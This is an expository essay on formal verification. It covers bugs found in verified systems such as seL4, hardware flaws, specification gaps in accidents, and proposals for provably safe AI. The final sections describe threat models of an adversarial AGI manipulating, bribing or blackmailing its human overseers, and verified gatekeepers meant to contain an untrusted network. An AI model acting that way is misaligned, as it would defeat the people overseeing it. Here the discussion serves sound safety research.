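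Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues (2017), in *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems*, examined IronFleet, Verdi and Chapar, three research prototypes with machine-checked proofs. They found 16 bugs by reading the code, disrupting the network and checking for bugs already known from other systems.

| Where the bug was | Number | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Code connecting the verified part to the operating system and network | 11 | A server crashed because it assumed that each request would arrive in one piece |
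| Verification tools | 3 | A tool reported success after the proving software had crashed |
| Specifications | 2 | A check compared a value with itself, in effect, and so could never fail |
| Verified protocols | 0 | None found in more than eight months |

The bug in IronFleet's tool resembles a joke that De Millo, Lipton and Perlis made in 1979 about a verifier that prints only the word "VERIFIED". The bug was in how the tool read the prover's output, not in the software that reasons about proofs. The tool read the line that gave the number of errors and stopped before the line reporting that the prover had crashed. When this happened, it would approve any program, even one that asserted something false.

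The other specification bug was more debatable. A network may deliver the same message twice, so a request to add 1 to a counter could add 2. IronFleet's program ignored duplicates, but its specification didn't require it to. Fonseca and colleagues changed seven lines to switch the protection off, and the program still passed verification. The developers replied that they had known about the omission and did not regard it as an error. Smith's first specification for the factoring program had the same weakness.

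For comparison, the researchers looked at a year of bug reports from four widely used systems without proofs. All four had protocol bugs, 12 in total. The numbers aren't directly comparable, since the unverified systems were larger and had far more features and users. Derek Jones raised a different objection in a 2017 mailing list post, *Empirical Study on the Correctness of, Formally Verified Distributed Systems*. He argued that the fair comparison is with systems checked by other techniques for the same cost. Nobody knows how many protocol bugs the three teams would have removed if they had spent the same effort on testing.

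### seL4 and its list of assumptions

seL4, an operating system kernel from a research group in Sydney, is probably the most thoroughly verified large program. A kernel is the part of an operating system that runs with full control of the machine, so a bug in it can damage anything else. seL4 is a microkernel, which leaves as much as possible to ordinary programs, so it is small, at roughly 10,000 lines of C.

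The proof connects several descriptions of the kernel. An abstract specification describes what each operation does, an executable specification adds the design, and the C code adds the details needed for speed. At each step, the team proved that the more detailed version can do nothing that the more abstract one forbids. They also proved security properties, including that no program can change data without permission. They could prove this property for the short abstract specification, and it then held for the C code too.

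At first the team still had to assume that the compiler was correct. They later removed this assumption with a tool that compares the C code with the compiled machine instructions. According to the blog microkerneldude, the tool translates both into a common form and proves them equivalent one short sequence at a time.

Klein, Andronick and colleagues (2014) report in *Comprehensive Formal Verification of an OS Microkernel* that the correctness proof took about 20 person-years, compared with 2.2 for designing and writing the kernel. At 220 working days a year, each person verified about two lines of C per day, no faster than the specialists of the 1970s. But nine of the 20 person-years went into tools and libraries that other projects could reuse, and the team thought it could verify a similar kernel in six person-years.

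Before the proof of the C code began, students were using the kernel and a second group was adapting it to another processor. They found 16 defects. The proof revealed another 144, many of them simple typing errors that could crash the kernel or give an attacker access. This comparison somewhat overstates the advantage of proof, because nobody had yet tested the code as thoroughly as a commercial product would be tested.

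Maurer had told De Millo and his co-authors that most of a proof remains valid after a careful change to the program. In the seL4 project, how much remained valid depended on the change. Small improvements in speed took about a day to write and two or three to verify. A new kind of permission changed less than 5 per cent of the code but took about a person-year to verify, because it broke assumptions that the rest of the proof relied on.

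The developers publish what they have not proved. The main items in seL4's *What the Proofs Assume* are as follows.

| Subject | Assumption |
|---|---|
| Assembly code | About 340 hand-written lines for Arm processors are correct |
| Starting up | About 1,200 lines of code load the kernel and set it up correctly |
| Hardware | The chip behaves as the model predicts, and nobody has tampered with it |
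| Caches, the processor's fast temporary memory | The kernel manages them correctly, without side effects |
| Other devices | No device writes over the kernel's memory |
| Secrecy | The hardware model includes every route by which information can leak |

The developers acknowledge that the last assumption is false. Only the proof of confidentiality depends on it, and they conclude that this proof rules out only leaks through the routes in the model. They also accept Fetzer's main point, writing that "there are no absolute guarantees about the physical world". They see the list as a strength, because someone who wants to trust the system can examine a few short items instead of thousands of lines of code.

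Later bugs show that the list of assumptions is a good guide to where to look for errors. According to the notes for seL4 version 16.0.0, a program with an out-of-date permission could request cache maintenance for memory that was no longer available. The kernel did not check that the memory was available, and crashed. The bug also affected verified versions for 32-bit Arm processors, because the proofs assume that cache maintenance is correct.

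The seL4 developers thanked the AI company Anthropic for reporting several problems when they announced version 17.0.0. They wrote that its audit had strengthened the kernel in the parts "that the formal proofs do not make guarantees about". This is the account of the people who wrote the proofs, but an outside auditor had good reason to report any bug it found in the verified part.

Heiser (2026), one of seL4's creators, notes that the proofs also apply only when the kernel runs on a single processor core, while most modern chips have several. A separate analysis of how long each operation can take went out of date, although neither the kernel nor the chip had failed, because Arm stopped publishing the instruction timings the team needed to build a model. The team has since repeated the analysis for processors with open designs.

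### When hardware departs from its model

In January 2018 researchers announced two weaknesses, Spectre and Meltdown, that affected most of the world's fast processors. These processors save time by guessing which instructions will come next and starting on them early. If a guess is wrong, the processor discards the results, so the program still gets the right answer, but any data it fetched along the way stays in the cache.

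Suppose a secret digit is 7, and the processor wrongly starts an instruction that uses the digit to choose one of ten places in memory, numbered 0 to 9. The processor discards the result, but it has already copied the contents of place 7 into the cache. Another program can then time a read of each place and find that place 7 is the fastest, so the digit must be 7.

The models in most proofs left out both the guessing and the time that instructions take, so discarded work had no effect in them. When somebody mentioned kernels with formal proofs on a security mailing list, Coopersmith (2026), an engineer at Oracle, replied that proofs had been no defence because processors "did things differently than our models of them assumed they did".

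This is true of secrecy but not of every property that people had proved. The chips still calculated correctly, so a theorem that a program gives the right answer was unaffected. seL4's proof of confidentiality did not cover leaks through timing, as its developers had said before 2018.

Researchers are now trying to add time to the model. *Clearing roadblocks to Time Protection verification for seL4* (Sison, 2026) describes a proposed defence in which the kernel divides the shared caches between programs, clears the processor's private stores whenever it switches programs, and waits so that every switch takes the same time. The researchers are adding these requirements to the existing proofs.

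But a proof can't add an instruction that the chip lacks. Sison (2026) describes tests in which Qian Ge found that the x86 processor and both Arm processors had no way to clear many of these stores, so software could not close some of the leaks. In such a case, chip designers can at least learn from an attempted proof what to add.

Rowhammer, which researchers described in 2014, is a more serious problem for proofs. Computer memory stores each bit as a tiny electric charge, in closely packed rows. If a program reads one row repeatedly and very quickly, charge can leak from the rows beside it until some of their bits change, so the program can alter data it has no permission to touch. Almost every proof about software assumes that memory keeps its contents until an instruction changes them, so Rowhammer threatens theorems about correct answers as well as those about secrecy.

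It also weakens the reply that program proofs are no worse than other applied mathematics. That reply depended on bits very rarely going wrong. Rare accidental faults are unlikely to strike the one bit that matters, but an attacker who can cause faults may be able to choose that bit. Engineers can respond with memory that corrects errors or refreshes its charges more often, but only experiments can show whether a particular memory chip is safe.

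### Where the errors were

In all these systems, people found most errors in the specifications, unproved code, tools and hardware descriptions around the verified part, and very few inside it. This counts against the view that proofs about abstract objects have no bearing on machines. It also favours Smith's diagnosis over Fetzer's, since most of the failures came from something missing in a model, not from a broken machine.

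However, the evidence about broken machines is weak. Fonseca and colleagues deliberately left hardware faults out of their study, and people who test software usually ignore a failure they can't repeat. Other evidence suggests that such faults are more common than most programmers assume. In 2021 Peter Hochschild and colleagues at Google reported that a few processor cores per several thousand machines calculated wrongly without warning. These were real examples of the defective subtraction circuit that Fetzer's argument depends on.

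There are also few verified systems to learn from. *Lessons from Formally Verified Deployed Software Systems* (Huang, Ebersold and colleagues, 2023) asks whether proof is confined to a handful of expensive projects, and notes that experts still disagree. The teams behind CompCert and seL4 were unusually skilled and chose programs that suited proof. They might have written better code than most people even without proof, so their results can't show how much an average team would gain from it. The 144 defects that the seL4 proof exposed are better evidence of what proof adds to skill, because the same skilled people had made those mistakes.

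Finally, these studies count a bug only when a system does something its developers or testers did not want, so nobody would have reported a bug if everyone had wanted the wrong thing.

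## Whether a proof can cover events outside the computer

In his 1989 draft reply to Fetzer, McCarthy asked what anyone could prove about a program that interacts with the outside world. He thought the discussion was "doomed to confusion" unless people separated what such a program does from what it brings about. The philosophers J. L. Austin and John Searle had made a similar distinction about speech. Commanding someone to stop is an illocutionary act, which depends on what the speaker says, while getting the person to stop is a perlocutionary act, which depends on the effect of saying it. McCarthy applied both terms to specifications.

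### McCarthy's control tower

His example was a program that does part of the work of an airport control tower. It can detect requests to land and determine whether an aircraft has landed and cleared the runway, whether an aircraft is too close to the one ahead, and whether a pilot has properly acknowledged an instruction. It can also clear a pilot to land, or tell a pilot to slow down or follow another aircraft.

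An illocutionary specification is a requirement on a program's inputs, outputs and internal data alone. For example, it might require that the program not clear an aircraft to land until the program's records show that the previous aircraft has left the runway. According to McCarthy, whether the program meets this requirement is a purely mathematical question, which people can settle from the program's text and the rules of the programming language.

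A perlocutionary specification is a requirement on what the program brings about in the world, in this case that the aircraft land safely. Suppose one aircraft is too close to the one ahead, and the program sends its pilot a message to slow down. The program has then met its illocutionary specification, even if the pilot's radio is broken. McCarthy listed the other conditions for a safe landing: the sensors must locate the aircraft correctly, the messages must get through, the pilots must obey, the aircraft must work, and every aircraft in the area must be using the system.

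McCarthy concluded that whether a program meets the perlocutionary specification can be a mathematical question only if there is a mathematical theory of how pilots and aircraft behave. Given such a theory, somebody might prove that any program that meets the illocutionary specification also meets the perlocutionary one. McCarthy thought this made program verification another branch of applied mathematics, with the same philosophical problems, "real or fake", as the others.

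Smith could have accepted all of this. A theory of pilots is a model, so in terms of his diagram the proof still does not reach actual pilots. But McCarthy showed that a proof can extend beyond the signals that enter and leave the computer to cover the landing, though its conclusion holds only as far as the theory is true.

The difficulty is finding a true theory, particularly of people. Barwise thought people were far harder to model than the solar system. Ladkin replied to Smith that human involvement does not make a specification less rigorous, and noted that researchers had formally specified parts of the flight crew's manual for the Airbus A320. He admitted that it is harder to ensure that a crew behaves as specified.

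A program can sometimes check an assumption instead of relying on it. If a pilot doesn't acknowledge an instruction, the control-tower program could keep other aircraft away until the pilot answers. The program then doesn't depend on every message getting through, though it still depends on pilots following the instructions they acknowledge.

### Assumptions, specification and requirement

In the 1990s Michael Jackson and Pamela Zave gave this kind of argument a standard form. They worked on requirements engineering, which means finding out what people need from a system and writing it down precisely. Their scheme is

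    W, S ⊢ R

R is the requirement, a statement about what should happen in the world. S is the specification of what the program does with its inputs and outputs. W is the set of domain assumptions about how the environment behaves whatever the program does. (The world model has this role in proposals to prove AI systems safe.) The symbol ⊢ means that R follows from W and S by deduction. In the control tower example, R is that the aircraft land safely, S is the illocutionary specification, and W is the theory of pilots and aircraft.

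To be sure that a system will meet its requirements, people need to know that the program meets its specification, that the specification and a description of the world outside the computer together entail the requirements, and that the description is true. Program verification deals with the first of these. The second is also a matter for proof, but deduction can't establish the third, because the description is about physical things.

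### Braking for an obstacle

Suppose a car is travelling at 20 metres per second (72 km/h) towards an obstacle. The requirement, R, is that the car does not hit the obstacle. The specification, S, is that the controller applies the brakes fully when the obstacle is 45 metres away. The assumptions, W, are that the obstacle stays still, the sensor measures the distance correctly, and the brakes act at once and reduce the car's speed by 5 metres per second every second.

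A car with speed v and deceleration a stops in a distance of v²/2a. Here that is 400/10, or 40 metres, so the car stops 5 metres short of the obstacle. This proves that W and S entail R.

On a wet road, the brakes may slow the car by only 2.5 metres per second every second. After braking over a distance d, the square of the speed is v² − 2ad, which at the obstacle is 400 − 2 × 2.5 × 45, or 175. The car therefore hits the obstacle at about 13 metres per second, or 48 km/h. The controller has met its specification and the proof contains no mistake, but one of the proof's premises is false on this road.

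The designers could instead assume only that the brakes provide at least 2.5. The car may then need 400/5, or 80 metres, to stop, so the controller has to start braking at that distance. The new proof also covers every road on which the brakes provide more than 2.5, because stronger braking always shortens the stopping distance.

| Road | Deceleration (m/s²) | Result of braking at 45 m | Result of braking at 80 m |
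|---|---|---|---|
| Dry | 5 | Stops 5 m short | Stops 40 m short |
| Wet | 2.5 | Hits at 13 m/s | Stops just at the obstacle |
| Icy | 1 | Hits at 18 m/s | Hits at 15 m/s |

Engineers call a model conservative if it assumes the worst value in a range instead of a typical one. With such a model, the designers don't need to know how slippery each road is, only that no road the car uses is worse than their limit. This partly answers an objection by Nancy Leveson, whom egdaylight quotes as writing that "complete discrete mathematical models do not exist of complex physical systems". The braking proof does not need a complete model. It leaves out the tyres, the rain and the temperature of the brakes, and its assumption can still be true.

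With this limit, the car brakes twice as early as it needs to on a dry road, and its sensor must detect obstacles at 80 metres. If the sensor works only up to 45 metres, the car must slow down to 15 metres per second, since 15²/5 is 45. To allow for ice as well, it would have to slow to about 9.5 metres per second. No limit above zero covers every possible surface, and as the limit approaches zero, the stopping distance grows without bound. Somebody therefore has to choose a limit, and only measurements of real roads, tyres and brakes can justify it.

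A cautious assumption about the road also doesn't protect against errors in other assumptions. If the brakes take half a second to act, the car covers 10 metres before it begins to slow. On a wet road, it hits the obstacle at about 7 metres per second even with the 80-metre rule. A careless designer could also make the proof trivial by assuming that obstacles never appear, because R would then follow even for a car with no brakes.

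### The landing at Warsaw

On 14 September 1993 a Lufthansa Airbus A320 ran off the end of a wet runway at Warsaw and hit an earth bank. Two of the 70 people on board died. The software that detects touchdown had worked as its designers specified.

An airliner slows down after landing using wheel brakes, reverse thrust from the engines, and spoilers, which are wing panels that cut lift and so press the wheels onto the runway. Full spoilers or reverse thrust in flight can be fatal, so the software had to block both until the aircraft was on the ground. It allowed the spoilers to deploy if both main landing-gear legs were carrying weight or the wheels were spinning at more than 72 knots. It allowed reverse thrust only if both legs were carrying weight.

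This specification meets the requirement only if an aircraft has weight on both legs or fast-spinning wheels soon after it lands. At Warsaw, controllers had warned the crew of wind shear, a sudden change in the wind, and the crew came in faster than usual with the right wing low. The Polish investigating commission found that the right leg touched down 770 metres from the start of the 2,800-metre runway and the left leg nine seconds later, at 1,525 metres. Until then only one leg carried weight, and the wheels did not spin fast enough on the wet surface. The aircraft travelled 755 metres along the runway before the spoilers and reverse thrust began to operate, and the wheel brakes began about four seconds later.

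The commission mainly blamed the crew's decisions after the warning about the wind, and added that the aircraft's design had limited their use of the brakes. The accident therefore doesn't show that better software alone would have saved the aircraft. But a proof of the program could not have revealed the problem, because the program did nothing that its specification forbade. To prove the requirement itself, somebody would at least have had to write the assumption down, and a pilot who read it might have thought of a light landing on one wheel in heavy rain.

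A conservative model would have been harder to find for the A320 than for the car. The condition requiring weight on both legs already guarded against reverse thrust in flight. In 1991 a reverser had deployed on a Lauda Air Boeing 767 as it climbed over Thailand, and all 223 people on board died. But a stricter condition for declaring a landing also delays the brakes after a real one. The car's designers could assume the worst about the road because the danger they were considering came only from weak braking, while the A320's designers had to guard against declaring a landing either too early or too late.

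### What the failure counts measured

If most failures resemble Warsaw, proving that a program meets its specification will prevent few of them. Ladkin wrote in the 1990s that over 95 per cent of failures in critical systems came neither from hardware nor from software that did not meet its specification. His source was *Analyzing software requirements errors in safety-critical embedded systems* (Lutz, 1993), a study of the Voyager and Galileo spacecraft.

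Lutz counted errors rather than accidents. The study covers 209 errors that could have had serious effects, 87 on Voyager and 122 on Galileo, which testers found when they put the parts of each system together. In 52 per cent of the Voyager errors and 47 per cent of the Galileo errors, the software did not meet its functional requirements. A proof is meant to find these errors, so the breakdown does not support Ladkin's figure.

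The study comes closer to supporting Smith on the human mistakes behind the errors. Lutz found that programmers had mostly misunderstood the requirements or not known about them, and that in nearly half of such cases the requirement was missing altogether. Other errors arose because software developers and systems engineers had not told each other how their parts worked. NASA (2013) described an internal review that similarly traced most of 130 root causes to a poor understanding of requirements and design, not to coding errors. However, one remedy Lutz recommended was writing formal specifications alongside the ordinary ones. Smith can therefore be right about what caused the errors even if formal methods help prevent them.

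In a study published in 1994, MacKenzie counted about 1,100 accidental deaths related to computers up to the end of 1992, fewer than the several thousand that Hoare later mentioned. MacKenzie attributed about 3 per cent of the deaths he counted to software errors and about 4 per cent to physical faults. Almost all the rest involved problems in how people and computers worked together. This supports Smith's view that correct programs are not enough, since a system's environment includes its users. But it does not show that the specifications were wrong in all these cases, because a crew can also misuse a well-designed system. A few crashes of large airliners can also account for most of the deaths in such a count.

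Leveson made an even stronger claim, that virtually all software accidents stem from unsafe requirements. In her February 2020 column in *Communications*, "Are You Sure Your Software Will Not Kill Anyone?", she said she based it on the hundreds of cases she had seen in 40 years, none of which came from a faulty implementation of requirements that were correct, complete and safe. She thought formal verification would not have prevented any of them.

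This is an expert's summary of long experience, and Leveson gave no table of cases that others could check. Her condition is also easy to meet, because an accident counts as a requirements failure whenever the requirements have a gap, even if the program also contains a coding error. The Therac-25, the radiation machine on which she had been an expert witness, had the same coding faults as an earlier model, whose hardware prevented them from harming anyone. The patients on the newer machine died because of both the faults and the missing hardware protection, and a proof that removed the faults might have saved some of them.

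Leveson also criticised a proposal to design software first and produce the requirements later, which she attributed to the National Academies' *Software for Dependable Systems* (2007). Its editors, Daniel Jackson, Millett and colleagues, replied that they had proposed no such thing, and she apologised for the mistake. They agreed with her about most of the misconceptions her column described. They advised working out the argument for a system's safety early and letting it shape the design, which makes the argument cheaper and more convincing. The designers of the braking car, for example, could choose its speed and sensor together once they knew how slippery a road they had to allow for.

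### One accident, two causes

In 1996 the first Ariane 5 rocket was lost because its navigation software, reused from Ariane 4, could not handle a number that was too large. Ladkin called this a requirements error, because the old program relied on a limit that nobody had carried over to the new rocket. Prokop, in *Historical Aerospace Software Errors Categorized to Influence Fault Tolerance*, classed it as a programming error. Both descriptions are accurate. The programmers assumed the software would fly on Ariane 4, so they left out a check that would have caught the number.

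In *Questioning the Role of Requirements Engineering in the Causes of Safety-Critical Software*, Johnson and Holloway warned that hindsight favours the first kind of verdict. Almost any failure can be blamed on inadequate requirements after an accident, because it is easy to assume that the engineers would have prevented the problem if they had known about it. The paper compared three surveys that had reached very different totals.

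| Survey | What it counted | Share due to requirements |
|---|---|---|
| UK Health and Safety Executive | Incidents in industrial process control | 40% |
| Vinter | More than 1,000 bug reports from seven projects | 24% |
| Beizer | More than 16,000 bug reports from US government projects | 8% |

Johnson and Holloway doubted that US government projects were three times as good at requirements as the companies Vinter studied. They thought the difference arose because Vinter used nine categories and Beizer used several dozen. The British survey also attributed 26 per cent of its incidents to hardware, so the broken machines Fetzer described are not always a negligible cause of incidents.

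In 2002 an engine on a Boeing 717 lost its fuel supply shortly after takeoff from Launceston in Australia. The engine's electronic controller had two channels, so that one could take over if the other failed. Some bits had changed in an unused part of one channel's memory, and investigators found cracked solder joints in the other. Both channels shut down, and a spring closed the fuel valve. Saying that the designers should have required the software to tolerate changed bits would draw attention away from the solder, and from the fact that both channels used the same kind of resistor and could crack in the same way. The crew landed safely on the other engine. About three weeks later, the left engine of the same aircraft failed, apparently for similar reasons.

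Accident reports may not contain enough information for a reliable classification. In a study of spacecraft accidents, Leveson found that several investigations implicated the software but never looked into how it was developed.

Smith's argument also concerns only some of the faults that these surveys classify as requirements problems. He was worried about models that omit something important, such as the moon. In Vinter's survey, 48 per cent of the requirements problems were misunderstandings and 27 per cent came from requirements that had changed. Only 19 per cent, or less than 5 per cent of all the bug reports, were missing constraints, the category closest to Smith's example.

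False assumptions probably account for a larger share of accidents than of bug reports. Testers find many ordinary coding mistakes before a system enters service, but if they share the programmers' false assumption, they are unlikely to test for it. Prokop studied 55 incidents between 1962 and 2023, mostly in spacecraft and aircraft, in which software had behaved unexpectedly. In 40 per cent of them, the program lacked code for a situation that nobody had anticipated or that the requirements had left out. In an overlapping 16 per cent, people could not reasonably have foreseen the problem. Ordinary programming errors also accounted for 16 per cent, and compilers and operating systems for none. Prokop acknowledged that some of these judgments were subjective.

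These figures support Smith's claim that missing assumptions are a common cause of serious failures, but not Leveson's claim that they cause virtually all such failures. They also suggest that better requirements documents would not prevent every failure. In 2007 the software on F-22 fighters failed when the planes crossed the international date line on their first overseas deployment. Prokop asked whether it was reasonable to expect anyone to write a requirement about the date line, or whether a realistic test of the flight would have been a better way to find the error.

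## Proposals for AI systems with proofs of safety

McCarthy needed a theory of how pilots behave in order to prove that aircraft would land safely. Since 2023 several researchers have proposed similar proofs for AI systems, based on mathematical models of whatever the systems might affect. They want proofs because they expect AI to become more capable than the people trying to control it.

### Proof against a smarter adversary

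Tegmark and Omohundro (2023) make the boldest case in *Provably safe systems*. They expect artificial general intelligence (AGI) to surpass the best people at tasks such as hacking, planning and persuasion. A malicious person could use such a system as a weapon, or the system could act against people without being told to. Tegmark and Omohundro therefore want designers to assume an adversary that will find any flaw.

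Tests give little protection against an adversarial AGI, as Roger Schell had seen with secure computers. Human guards are no safer, since an AGI might persuade, bribe or blackmail them. But no system, however intelligent, can prove a false theorem or do what is provably impossible.

Tegmark and Omohundro also argue from logic. A computer has a finite number of states. If a safety property holds in all of them, a proof exists, because in principle somebody could check every state. If no proof exists, some state must violate the property, and a sufficiently powerful AGI may find that state. This argument is correct for a computer that behaves as its description requires, but the proof may be too long for anyone to find, so a system without a known proof could still be safe. Tegmark and Omohundro accept this, but reply that people would then have to rely on other evidence of safety, which an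 adversary could fake.

Checking a proof is much easier than finding one. The checker for Metamath, a library of formal mathematics, is about 300 lines of code. People can therefore let an AI they don't trust write both a program and its proof, as long as it doesn't write the checker. They need to understand only the checker and the specification. In 2023 the best result Tegmark and Omohundro could cite was an AI that proved 82.6 per cent of Metamath's theorems. They expected rapid progress, and three years later Alpöge used Claude to find a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, which Lean checked.

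### Chips that run only proved code

Tegmark and Omohundro's plan relies on proof-carrying code, which George Necula proposed in the 1990s. A program comes with a formal proof that it meets a specification, and the computer checks the proof before running the program. They want to combine this with "provably compliant hardware", meaning devices that provably meet their own specifications. Their examples include a lock that opens only for the correct key, a plane that won't fly into buildings, and a GPU, the kind of chip that runs most AI, that won't run code without a proof. If every powerful chip worked this way, a criminal who copied an AI system could not run it.

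They illustrate the plan with the example of a terrorist group that uses an AGI to design a virus, hires a laboratory to make the DNA, and spreads the virus with drones. Proofs could stop the attack at several points. The GPUs would run only programs certified as safe, the design program would produce only molecules provably safe for people, and neither the DNA synthesis machine nor the drones would operate without a proof of safety.

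*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024), which Tegmark and Omohundro co-wrote, lists a more modest device among the easier tasks: a DNA synthesiser that provably cannot make certain pathogens. If the machine compares each order with a list of forbidden sequences, its specification is illocutionary in McCarthy's sense, because it concerns only the machine's inputs and outputs. "Safe for people" is a perlocutionary specification, and proving it would require a theory of which molecules cause disease.

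Today's AI systems are mostly neural networks, which store what they have learned as a huge number of weights. These are too messy to verify easily, so Tegmark and Omohundro expect most of the powerful programs people deploy under their plan not to be neural networks. A neural network would discover a method, and another AI would extract it and rewrite it as ordinary code with a proof. They argue that this need not make the program slower or less capable, because the advantage of neural networks is in learning a method, not in running it. They acknowledge that this view is controversial.

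The proposals would protect nuclear weapons and biological laboratories first, then GPUs and the factories that make them. They would also start with specifications that are easy to write, such as a rule that nobody can get into a computer without valid credentials, and leave "don't harm humans" for later.

### World model, specification and verifier

Dalrymple and colleagues group this plan with other approaches that they call guaranteed safe AI. They argue that tests alone can't justify high confidence in a dangerous system. OpenAI spent months evaluating ChatGPT, yet users bypassed its safeguards within a day of its release. A self-driving car may cover a million miles safely, but that record could stop predicting its future safety if other drivers became more aggressive around such cars.

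The framework has three components. One of them, the world model, takes in a state of the world and an action by the AI, and produces the possible next states with their probabilities. For a self-driving car, the state might include its speed and its distance from a pedestrian. If the designers can't estimate how likely the pedestrian is to step into the road, the model can include both possibilities without probabilities, and the proof must cover both.

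An AI's policy is the rule by which it chooses actions. For a given policy and world model, the safety specification defines a number between 0 and 1, such as the probability that the car hits somebody. The verifier calculates that number or an upper limit on it. The system qualifies if the result is within an acceptable range, which Dalrymple and colleagues think the public should ideally help to set.

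"Towards Guaranteed Safe AI" grades the ways of building each of its three components by how much safety they would provide if they worked. Each component has its own scale, so level 3 on one is not equivalent to level 3 on another.

| Level | World model | Safety specification | Verifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | None | None | No quantitative guarantee |
| 1 | Black-box simulator | Verdicts of human judges | Improvised tests |
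| 2 | Machine-learned causal models, compared with human-made ones | Ordinary language that a black-box AI interprets | Standard tests |
| 3 | Causal models that experts have fully audited | Handwritten rules for limited properties | Randomised tests |
| 4 | Models proved to be sound simplifications of physics | Logic, with neural networks to recognise human concepts | Automated attacks on the system from outside |
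| 5 | None, because the specification covers every possible world | AI-written parts that people have audited | Automated attacks that also use its internal states |
| 6 | – | Handwritten rules for comprehensive properties | Search that would cover every input if it ran forever |
| 7 | – | Everything people might want, in every context | Levels 5 and 6 combined |
| 8 | – | – | Search with known coverage after a finite time |
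| 9 | – | – | Proved limit on the probability of failure |
| 10 | – | – | The same, with a proof short enough for people to read |

Strong guarantees require a verifier at level 8 or above. Level 9 is enough for a formal proof, because a simple program can check a proof that no person could read. Designers can mix levels within one system, for example by modelling a sensor far more rigorously than they model the people around it.

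### What a certificate guarantees

The verifier's result comes with a certificate, which is evidence that a simple program can check. *Safeguarded AI* (Dalrymple, 2024) gives the general form of such a result: if a precondition is true at one time, the probability that a postcondition is true at a later time lies within a stated range. This is much like a Hoare triple with a probability attached. In one example, the AI must have less than a 1 in 10,000 chance of harming somebody who would have been unharmed if it had done nothing.

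That probability is calculated within the world model, so the certificate establishes only that P(harm | the model is right) is below 0.0001. Suppose people have good reason to think that the model has a 99 per cent chance of being right. If they assume the worst, that a wrong model always leads to harm, then

    P(harm) ≤ 0.99 × 0.0001 + 0.01 × 1 ≈ 0.0101

The overall limit is about 1 in 100, and nearly all of it comes from doubt about the model. A better proof could reduce the first term but not the doubt about the model.

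This doubt also grows with time. Dalrymple and colleagues assume that the probability of the model being wrong at each step is at most ε. A policy that provably meets its specification in the model for n steps will then meet it in the real world with a probability of at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. If ε is 1 in 100,000, this lower bound is 99 per cent for 1,000 steps but only 37 per cent for 100,000. They suggest monitoring the running system for signs that the model is wrong, and approving some systems only for a limited period. The value of ε must come from evidence about the world, so the certificate is what Fetzer called a relative verification.

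### Checking actions instead of weights

Dalrymple wrote the 2024 paper as a programme director at the Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a British public research funder. The paper proposed a "gatekeeper", a process for deciding which AI systems to deploy. AI models would help experts write the world model and specification, and people would audit every change. Other AI models would train a network to be easy to verify and would search for a proof that the trained network was safe. A formally verified program would check the proof.

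A variant avoids this by checking each action while the system runs. An untrusted AI proposes an action, and a small verified component allows it only if there is a proof that a simple backup controller could still make the system safe afterwards. If the proof fails or takes too long, the backup takes over.

In the braking car example, the car is travelling at 20 metres per second and needs at most 80 metres to stop, even on a wet road. The backup controller applies the brakes fully. Suppose the car is 110 metres from an obstacle and the AI proposes to hold its speed for one second. That would leave 90 metres, which is enough, so the checker allows it. The AI then proposes the same again. That would leave only 70 metres, so the checker rejects the proposal and the backup controller brakes at once, stopping the car at least 10 metres from the obstacle.

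The proof of safety is by induction, like the proof of a loop invariant. The car starts in a state from which its brakes can stop it before it reaches the obstacle, and every action the checker allows leaves it in another such state. The proof depends on the car's speed, its distance from the obstacle and its brakes, but not on the network's weights, so it would hold even for a badly trained or malicious network, provided that every action went through the checker.

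The backup is essential because switching off a moving car's controller doesn't make the car safe. The checker must also work fast enough to keep up with the car. It may reject harmless actions, for instance if the obstacle was about to move, so the AI is useful only if the checker can approve most of the actions the AI needs to take.

Dalrymple and colleagues compare using a checker with older proposals to "box" a powerful AI by restricting how it can communicate or act. The checker lets the AI take any action it can show to be safe.

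### ARIA changes course

ARIA's £59 million programme, Safeguarded AI, began in mid-2024 and is due to finish at the end of 2027. Its original aim was to demonstrate a gatekeeper in at least one practical field, such as balancing an electricity grid or planning clinical trials. Dalrymple hoped this would help persuade the world to use the most advanced AI only with quantitative guarantees of safety.

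The programme's list of funded projects includes 22 on theory, mostly about mathematical languages for world models, specifications and certificates. ARIA also funded early work on applications. In April 2025 the University of Oxford (2025) announced a project that would use PRISM, a tool for verifying probabilistic models, to provide guarantees for AI that analyses business processes.

In November 2025 ARIA cancelled the part of the programme that would have spent £18 million on machine learning. Dalrymple explained in an ARIA interview, *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), that AI models had improved faster than expected and would probably develop many of the abilities the programme needed without a dedicated team. ARIA redirected the money to tools for writing and checking proofs.

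ARIA later dropped its planned second round of projects on physical systems. According to its current *Safeguarded AI* programme page, the agency had hoped to show a safer way to deploy AI than a general-purpose chat service. It had hypothesised that developers might not make high-risk AI openly available, but progress had since disproved this.

Nora Ammann, who succeeded Dalrymple as director, set out the new plan in May 2026. She writes in *Safeguarded AI* that timely international agreement on gatekeepers has become less likely. The programme now aims to make society more resilient, starting with cybersecurity. ARIA has put £22 million into eight projects, whose aims range from containing AI agents to protecting code on millions of Android devices. Another call for proposals opened in September 2026. Innovate UK Business Connect's *ARIA* describes eight-week rounds of work, with a separate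 team attacking each verified system.

ARIA's programme set out to prove that AI systems were safe, but it now mainly uses AI to prove that other software and hardware are secure. This second task is closer to the work that produced seL4, and it has a better record. In HACMS, an earlier American military programme, verified components including seL4 withstood sustained attacks by testers, even on a helicopter with people on board. ARIA still treats it as an open question whether AI can help extend such proofs to industrial software at a useful speed.

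### Built and proposed

The parts of these proposals are at very different stages.

| Part | What people have built | What the proposals add |
|---|---|---|
| Proof checkers | Small, reliable checkers for mathematics and software | One system for certificates about software, physical processes and neural networks |
| Verified software | Compilers, kernels and components of military vehicles | Proofs of large production systems, with AI doing most of the work |
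| Hardware | Chips that protect secret keys | Chips that run only code with a proof, and provably detect tampering |
| World models | Handmade models for aircraft and self-driving cars | AI-written models of more complex systems, which experts can audit |
| Specifications | Rules for avoiding collisions or staying within a safe region | Definitions of harm that apply in almost any situation |

SAILS, one of ARIA's application teams, has made some progress towards a world model for pharmaceutical supply chains. It interviewed more than 80 people who work in them and built mathematical models of the processes they described. ARIA reports that the team is now working with companies to build and test AI products. The interviews and models are finished, but they don't yet amount to a guarantee about an AI system in use.

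Dalrymple and colleagues cite research in which language models write world models as computer programs, which people can read more easily than a neural network's weights. They think the main difficulty will be making these world models predict accurately. Ammann's plan includes tools that would let people and AI write models and specifications together. The tools would also show people unusual cases and hidden assumptions. Ammann expects auditing specifications and assumptions to become more important as AI takes over the proofs, because people will then have to place most of their trust in them.

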